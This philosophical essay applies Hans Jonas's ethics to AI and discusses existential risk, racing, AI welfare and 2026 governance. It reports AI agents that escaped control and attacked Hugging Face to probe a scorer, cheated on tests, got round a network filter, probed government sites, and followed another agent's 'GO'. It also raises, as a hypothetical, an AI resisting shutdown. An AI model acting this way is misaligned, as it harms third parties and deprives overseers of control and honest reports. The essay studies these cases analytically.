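A much more serious case occurred four years later, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part.

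The investigators write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, the program that marked the agents' work, rather than stealing answers. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and how training produced them. The quotation marks suggest some unease about the word. Jonas objected to this kind of language in 1953.

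The idea of purpose does help explain the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. If their goal had been to steal answers, they would have had no reason to continue once they had the right one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in many cases agents went on for days after finding it, because they wrongly assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had found it. METR can therefore tell two possible goals apart by what the agents did, much as Rosenblueth and Wiener's observer could tell whether a car was chasing a man. OpenAI's own purpose, to find out what its models could do, explains very little of this behaviour, and the attack did not improve their scores.

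Jonas could call the attack a malfunction, like a clock running fast, but a clock does not look for another way when someone blocks the first. He could also trace the goal back to the trainers, since training rewards models for passing tests. OpenAI found that one training run behind the model chiefly responsible increasingly produced complex forms of cheating, which the training then reinforced. The goal was therefore probably a distorted version of something people had wanted. But its origin does not settle whose goal it is, since Jonas never doubted that a fox's hunger is its own, even though natural selection produced it.

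Jonas would have to say that the hunger is the fox's own because a fox without food dies, and that the agents had nothing comparable to lose. This reply is consistent, but it shows that "having a purpose" combines two ideas, that a goal explains what a system does and that reaching the goal matters to the system. He had little reason to separate them, because in animals they occur together. The attack on Hugging Face provides good evidence that a goal explained what the agents did, but none that settles whether reaching it mattered to them. METR's wording is accurate if "motivated" means only that the goal explains the behaviour.

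Even in this sense it is unclear what the goal belonged to. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure in such tests can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Agents also took over goals from one another. One had recorded in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. The size of the drop OpenAI reports suggests that the goal belonged to the model in a particular setting, and not to the model itself as hunger belongs to a fox, although people also behave differently under different orders and in different company.

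Misunderstanding what users want does not always explain such behaviour either. METR (2025) examined the reasoning that AI systems wrote out while working on its tests and concluded that they were aware that cheating went against their users' intentions and cheated anyway. "Aware" is ambiguous in the same way as "motivated". It may mean only that the system's processing included accurate information about what the user wanted, and that the system did something else. Even so, the goal that explained the behaviour differed from the user's purpose, which could happen with Jonas's pilot but never with his torpedo.

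### What a system will do, whether anyone can wrong it, and who answers for it

People may ask whether an AI system has purposes of its own because they want to predict its behaviour, to know whether people can wrong it, or to know who is responsible for the damage it does. Jonas's answer is much more useful for some of these aims than for others.

Jonas's argument that only living things have purposes of their own is almost no help in predicting what an AI system will do. A torpedo can sink a ship whether or not it has any stake in the outcome, and a system without a metabolism may still resist being switched off. An animal flees because its existence is at stake, but an AI agent may avoid interruption because it could not otherwise finish its task. From outside, the two may look much alike. To find out what a system will do, people have to study its training and test its behaviour in many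 settings, which is the method Jonas's opponents recommended.

For Jonas, whether an AI system has purposes of its own matters to whether anyone can wrong it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he argued that living things have a moral claim on us because they have purposes of their own. If nothing is at stake for an AI system, deleting it takes nothing away from it, however skilfully it pleads. On both his account and the organisational account, a simple cell that chemists assembled in a laboratory would have purposes of its own, but even the most capable language model would not.

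Jonas's argument supports only a conditional answer. He gave reasons for thinking that a being that must act in order to exist has something at stake, but he did not show that nothing else could. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon matter morally, either because they are conscious or because they have sufficiently rich agency. Jonas would have rejected agency as a basis for moral status unless the agent also had needs. In 2025 Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, let some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly for the models' own sake in case it matters, a simple precaution that did not require settling the philosophical question.

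Engineers could also change the facts on which the conditional answer depends. Suppose someone built an AI agent with no backup copy, which had to earn money to pay for the computers that stored and ran it and lost part of itself whenever it earned too little. It would maintain some of the conditions for its own survival, as a cell does, so Jonas could no longer say that it exists whether or not it acts. It would still fall well short of full closure, because it would not make its own chips. Jonas distinguished things by their organisation rather than their material, although in 1966 only living things had to act in order to exist.

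Deciding who is responsible for damage caused by an AI system does not require deciding whether the system has purposes. A dog has purposes of its own, and its owner still pays when it bites the postman. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had purposes.

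OpenAI wrote after the attack that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true, but people can still be responsible for those actions, just as a zookeeper who leaves a gate open is responsible for what the lion does. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May and that early signs should have prompted a faster response. It also says that companies must keep their systems under "meaningful human control".

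The agents that refused to join the attack are a harder case for Jonas, who thought that only a being able to recognise a claim can be responsible. Some of them wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it, which no torpedo could do. Whether they recognised a claim or only reflected their training on what people have written about right and wrong raises the same dispute about roles and stakes. In either case, the agents could not compensate Hugging Face or bear a penalty. Jonas's commander treated a pilot as only a device. The people who run AI systems have an interest in the opposite mistake, because treating a device as a pilot lets them shift the blame onto it.

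## What the ethics implies for advanced AI

Jonas never wrote an ethics of artificial intelligence. The publisher of his 1979 book lists its subjects as nuclear war, ecological damage, genetic engineering "and the like". Jonas came closest to AI in an essay from the same year and in an interview late in life. Anyone applying his ethics to AI therefore has to supply the facts about the technology and decide which of his rules apply to those facts.

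### What Jonas said about computers

In *Towards a Philosophy of Technology* (1979), Jonas traced modern technology from the steam engine through chemistry to electronics and biology. A steam engine does work that people and horses used to do, but electronics, he wrote, "creates a range of objects imitating nothing" (quoted in a reader's summary, *Philosophy of Technology*, 2009). These objects also meet new needs. Earlier civilisations would have had no use for a computer, whereas modern society can't run without them. He also warned that automation might make people obsolete by taking away the work in which they had proved themselves.

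The remark about imitation no longer holds, since engineers train language models on texts that people wrote. Lopes (2025), in *A filosofia da tecnologia em Hans Jonas*, treats the essay as Jonas's most direct account of what modern technology is, but computers take up only a small part of the essay. According to de Oliveira, Jonas considered biology the most dangerous stage, because at that stage the user of the technology becomes its object.

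The interviewers asked Jonas whether computers and neural networks that help reach a decision share responsibility for it. In his answer, which Ngono and Tambanga quote in *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA*, he said that subjects make decisions and bear the responsibility for them, and that a machine can never take this responsibility from them. He dismissed as pure speculation the idea that an automaton might come alive and cause trouble of its own will. He worried instead that people might come to value a smoothly running social machinery above the individual.

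Jonas was ruling out a danger that depends on the machine having a will. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 caused trouble, though nobody has settled whether they had a will, so his answer gives no reassurance about such systems.

### Three applications and a critic

Ngono and Tambanga build on Jonas's myth in which God gives up his power and leaves the world to human care. They ask whether human powerlessness could make AI responsible in the same way. They argue that power is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible being also needs a will and feelings that let it recognize a moral claim. They conclude that the more capable AI becomes, the more responsibility falls on the people who design and use it.

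This establishes who is responsible for AI but gives them little guidance. *The crisis of individual responsibility in technological societies* adds the difficulty that complex systems do not respond to our actions in a simple, predictable way. Trained models are an example, since their makers often learn what the models can do only by testing them.

Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, draws a much more drastic conclusion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He predicted in *Time* that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on earth would die. He demanded an indefinite worldwide halt, with limits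 on computing power for training and, if necessary, air strikes on data centres that broke the rules.

Henriques uses Jonas's rule that bad forecasts should take priority over good ones to defend Yudkowsky's proposed halt to AI development. If Yudkowsky is right and nobody stops, everyone alive dies and future generations never exist. If he is wrong and everyone stops, people lose only some technical progress and commercial competition. Henriques holds that a mere possibility of destruction is enough to justify the halt. He also points out that the danger doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious.

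The comparison is too favourable to the halt, because it leaves out whatever good AI would have done and the danger of enforcing the ban. The threshold is also too low, since a mere possibility of disaster would have stopped the Long Island particle accelerator too. Henriques would do better to argue that the danger is realistic. He cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster through loss of control at 10 per cent. Other respondents were asked about the chance of such a disaster from any AI-related cause, and their median was 5 per cent. The broader risk can't be smaller than the narrower one, so these numbers are unreliable, but they show that many people in the field take the danger seriously.

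The air strikes are harder to judge by Jonas's ethics. At the end of the 1979 essay, translated into Danish as *Hen imod en teknologietik*, Jonas wrote that averting catastrophe comes before everything else and suspends prohibitions that people otherwise may not break. Taken alone, this could justify bombing a data centre. But Yudkowsky accepted that enforcement might carry some risk of nuclear war, and Jonas ruled out rescuing anything by means that could destroy humanity. Jonas concluded that people must never let humanity get into a lifeboat situation in the first place. His ethics can therefore support a halt that states agree on early, but not one that a state enforces at the risk of a nuclear exchange.

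In *La última frontera de la filosofía*, Moreta Reyes (2025) combines Jonas's ideas with those of Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom. In his account, Jonas explains why we owe the future something, Parfit explains how to think about that obligation without reference to particular people, and Bostrom turns it into a research programme on existential risk (threats that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). All three think extinction would be a unique disaster, but they disagree about why, which affects what people should do about AI.

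Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to the whole discussion of existential risk from AI. They do not mention Jonas, but their criticism applies to anyone who puts the worst case first. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many of these papers defined AI by comparing it with human beings, and a considerable number assumed that it would become conscious or self-aware. Others calculated probabilities of catastrophe, which the reviewers think made guesses look precise. Hardly any discussed who owns the data centres, where the chips come from or what governments want. Bareis and colleagues conclude that politicians should give their limited attention to present harms and the power of large technology companies.

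The review is a reason to demand better evidence, but it cannot show that loss of control is implausible, because a danger can be real even when the arguments for it are poor. Its sample also predates the incidents of 2026 and, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, omits work published elsewhere. Much of the technical evidence on how AI systems behave appears in company reports and preprints.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States that tested whether discussion of existential risk from AI distracts from its present harms. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. This is evidence against distraction among the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have only so much time to draft and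 debate bills.

Jonas would have accepted part of the criticism. In the 1979 essay he distinguished threats to survival from problems that threaten the idea of what a human being is. He said the second kind were already here and needed philosophers more, since everyone agrees that catastrophe must be prevented. He was too optimistic about that agreement, since people dispute whether AI poses a catastrophe to prevent.

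The review's best point is that few papers discuss money and infrastructure. Whether anyone can hold back depends on who controls the chips and data centres, and unless we know who that is, we can't say who should follow Jonas's rule.

### Applying the rule step by step

Some harms from AI are easier to undo than others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights because it doesn't know who has copies. Dependence is also hard to reverse. De Oliveira quotes Jonas's comparison of having a technological power and using it to being able to breathe and having to breathe. A hospital that has let AI read its scans for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can read them.

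Jonas's absolute ban covers only risks to the existence or essence of humanity, so most uses of AI fall outside it. Loss of control over systems more capable than their makers clearly falls within it if the danger is realistic. A gradual loss of human influence could too, even if no system ever rebelled. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and that this reason disappears as AI takes over the work. Jonas wrote that as society becomes easier to manage "at the price of individual autonomy", people must at some point ask whether the whole human enterprise is worthwhile.

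| Harm | Can people undo it? | Is humanity as a whole at stake? | What Jonas's ethics requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer false information | Yes | No | Ordinary law and morality |
| Many office workers lose their jobs within a few years | In part, slowly | No | Weighing costs and benefits, without frivolity |
| Published weights help someone to make a pandemic virus | No | Possibly | A ban, if the danger is realistic |
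| People lose control of systems more capable than they are | Probably not | Yes | A ban, if the danger is realistic |
| People gradually hand over the decisions that matter most | Less easily each year | Yes, because responsibility disappears | Limits set early |

The fourth row is about the burden of proof. In criminal law, doubt favours the accused. Jonas reversed this for technology with the phrase *in dubio pro malo*, which means that when in doubt, people should believe the worse forecast. Under this rule, the developer has to show that the system will stay under control, even if critics can't show that it will escape.

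Nobody can prove that a risk is zero, but industries have found a workable version of this burden of proof. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case, a documented argument that their installation is safe enough to operate. An AI developer could write one too, although the case would have to rely on tests that the system might recognise as tests. Under Jonas's rule, the developer must not go ahead if the argument fails. Under Henriques's version, nobody could go ahead, because disaster always remains possible.

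Jonas's rule also needs someone who can obey it. Jonas wrote that in the realm of collective action "doer, deed, and effect are no longer the same" as they are between neighbours. In the 1979 essay he named competition as one of the forces that keep technology moving, and thought the odds of stabilising technology might be better under socialism, "provided it is worldwide". If a single company stops training an AI system, the only effect may be that someone else builds it.

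Larger groups have sometimes held back. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California the following year. The research community was small, the delay was short and few companies yet had money at stake. AI developers are under much greater commercial and military pressure. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make, so governments could monitor it more easily than laboratory work on DNA.

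Jonas's ethics thus allows most uses of AI, but it forbids building a system that might realistically escape human control until there is a convincing case that it will not. One company can't achieve this alone, so Jonas's ethics also obliges governments to work for a common limit.

### What delay would cost

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest argument for accepting some risk. He considers only the interests of people now alive. If superhuman AI could cure most diseases and perhaps ageing, building it resembles a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Under many of his assumptions, people alive today should accept even a high chance of catastrophe, though often with a short pause just before full deployment.

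About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths, which defenders of a halt should not treat as a minor loss.

Jonas had an answer in his essay on medical experiments, where he called medical progress an optional goal. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation also risks only his own life, whereas the builders of a superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused and people not yet born. The claim that medical progress is optional will sound callous to someone whose child is ill. The objection about consent is stronger, and it holds even if the benefits are as large as Bostrom supposes.

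A halt could also be narrower than his comparison implies. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers develop drugs, but it can do little else. Governments could stop training of the most capable general systems and let scientists keep building tools like AlphaFold. The halt would still rule out any cure that only a general system could have found.

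### Racing to prevent something worse

Developers often say that they would prefer a slower pace, but that less careful rivals would take their place if they slowed down. They are arguing that building a dangerous system averts a greater evil, the same reason for which Jonas allowed a statesman to risk his country.

As in the asteroid case, his exception does not strictly apply, because humanity might not survive a failure. But if the rival is going to take the risk anyway, the sensible course is again to make that risk as small as possible.

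Whether joining the race reduces the risk depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careless company working alone would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent, and a careful one with a probability of 10 per cent. If competition left these figures unchanged, the careful company would reduce the risk by joining. But competition may make both hurry, raising the figures to 30 and 15 per cent. If each is equally likely to finish first, the total risk is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent if the careful company had stayed out. If the careless company is already racing against someone else, its figure is 30 per cent whatever the careful one does, and joining reduces the risk.

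The argument for racing is thus sound in some circumstances, and those who use it should give the public evidence that those circumstances hold. They are poor judges of this because they stand to gain from concluding that they do. Every competitor can also make the same argument about the others, and then all of them race even though each would rather not. Henriques quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observes that fatalism makes the race inevitable and that people then use its inevitability as an excuse to speed up.

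Physicists joined the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Joseph Rotblat had learned that the Germans had given up, and he left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, so a race may continue even after the reason for starting it is gone.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the racing argument as policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is defensible if rivals would keep racing regardless. Under Jonas's ethics, a company in this position would also have to press for a limit that binds everyone, because it has said it will not pause alone without such a lead.

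### The size of the future

In his best-known argument, Bostrom multiplies the chance of survival by the number of people who could still live. If a billion people can live on earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Moreta Reyes derives the same number from a million years at roughly today's population, but those figures give only about 10¹⁴. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

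Such numbers can justify the gambles Jonas forbade, even though they appear to support him. Suppose humanity can either stay on earth safely, with 10¹⁶ lives to come, or build an AI that has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 1 per cent chance of opening up the galaxy to 10¹⁹ people. The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁷ lives, ten times that of safety, so someone who simply maximises expected lives has to take it.

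Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is meant to prevent this. But he also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently falls far short of its potential, so if people lived well on earth for a billion years but declined to build advanced AI, they might already have suffered one. For Jonas they would have done their duty, since merely possible people have no claim to exist.

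Moreta Reyes's combination of Jonas, Parfit and Bostrom fails at this point. On AI, Jonas's version is safer because nobody can use it to argue that an enormous benefit justifies an enormous risk. But it also gives him less to say to people who want humanity to spread beyond the earth.

### Artificial successors

Some writers hold that the end of humanity would be no tragedy if AI took its place. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called such machine successors our "mind children". Bareis and colleagues report a milder proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who want to prepare humanoid robots as heirs in case human beings die out. Moreta Reyes leaves open whether an ethics of the future should protect *Homo sapiens* or consciousness in any form.

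Jonas cannot reject AI heirs to humanity simply because they would not be human, since his argument protects responsible beings of any kind. An AI that could recognise what it owed to others, and could also fail to do it, would meet much of what that argument requires.

But nobody knows how to establish that an AI meets this condition. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would learn by imitating people, and a system can imitate the language of conscience without being answerable to anything. If Jonas was right that only beings with something to lose have purposes, then a planet of machines without needs would contain nothing that mattered to anyone. If people replaced themselves with such machines by mistake, the loss would be total and permanent, and nobody would be left to notice it. The burden of proof therefore lies with those who propose the replacement.

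If humanity were dying out for other reasons, Jonas's ethics would be compatible with artificial heirs, because a world with some chance of responsibility is better than one with none. It would not allow anyone to cause that extinction. His idea of genuine human life also included sharing the earth with other living things, so heirs on a planet without plants and animals would fall short in that respect.

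### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI came close to following Jonas's rule on 7 August 2026, when it acted on a bad forecast before anyone had confirmed it. Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI (September 2026) writes in *Path to Astra* that it also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

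On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. The release need not violate Jonas's ban, since cyberattacks can do terrible damage without threatening humanity as a whole. But the company that wanted to sell the model also decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

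Later that month OpenAI announced another, larger pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it instead to incidents over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

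While the pause lasts, OpenAI bears the burden of proof, as Jonas would want. But the pause came late by his standard, because he wanted people to imagine the harm in advance and stop before it happened. OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company and probed government sites.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", a title close to that of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. With evaluators, a developer would no longer judge its own case alone. The other two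 steps would create the common agent that Jonas's rule needs, and no company can take them by itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

In the preface to his 1979 book, which de Oliveira quotes, Jonas called for an ethics that would restrain human power "by means of voluntary brakes". In late September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures may improve how each company manages its risks. But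 the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that fears the others will cheat has the same reason to race as before.

Jonas looked to public policy for restraint, so his voluntary brakes could be laws that people had chosen for themselves. The accord is voluntary in a weaker sense, because each company can stop restraining itself whenever it likes. A worldwide limit would mean little without the United States and China, which agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange is due by November.
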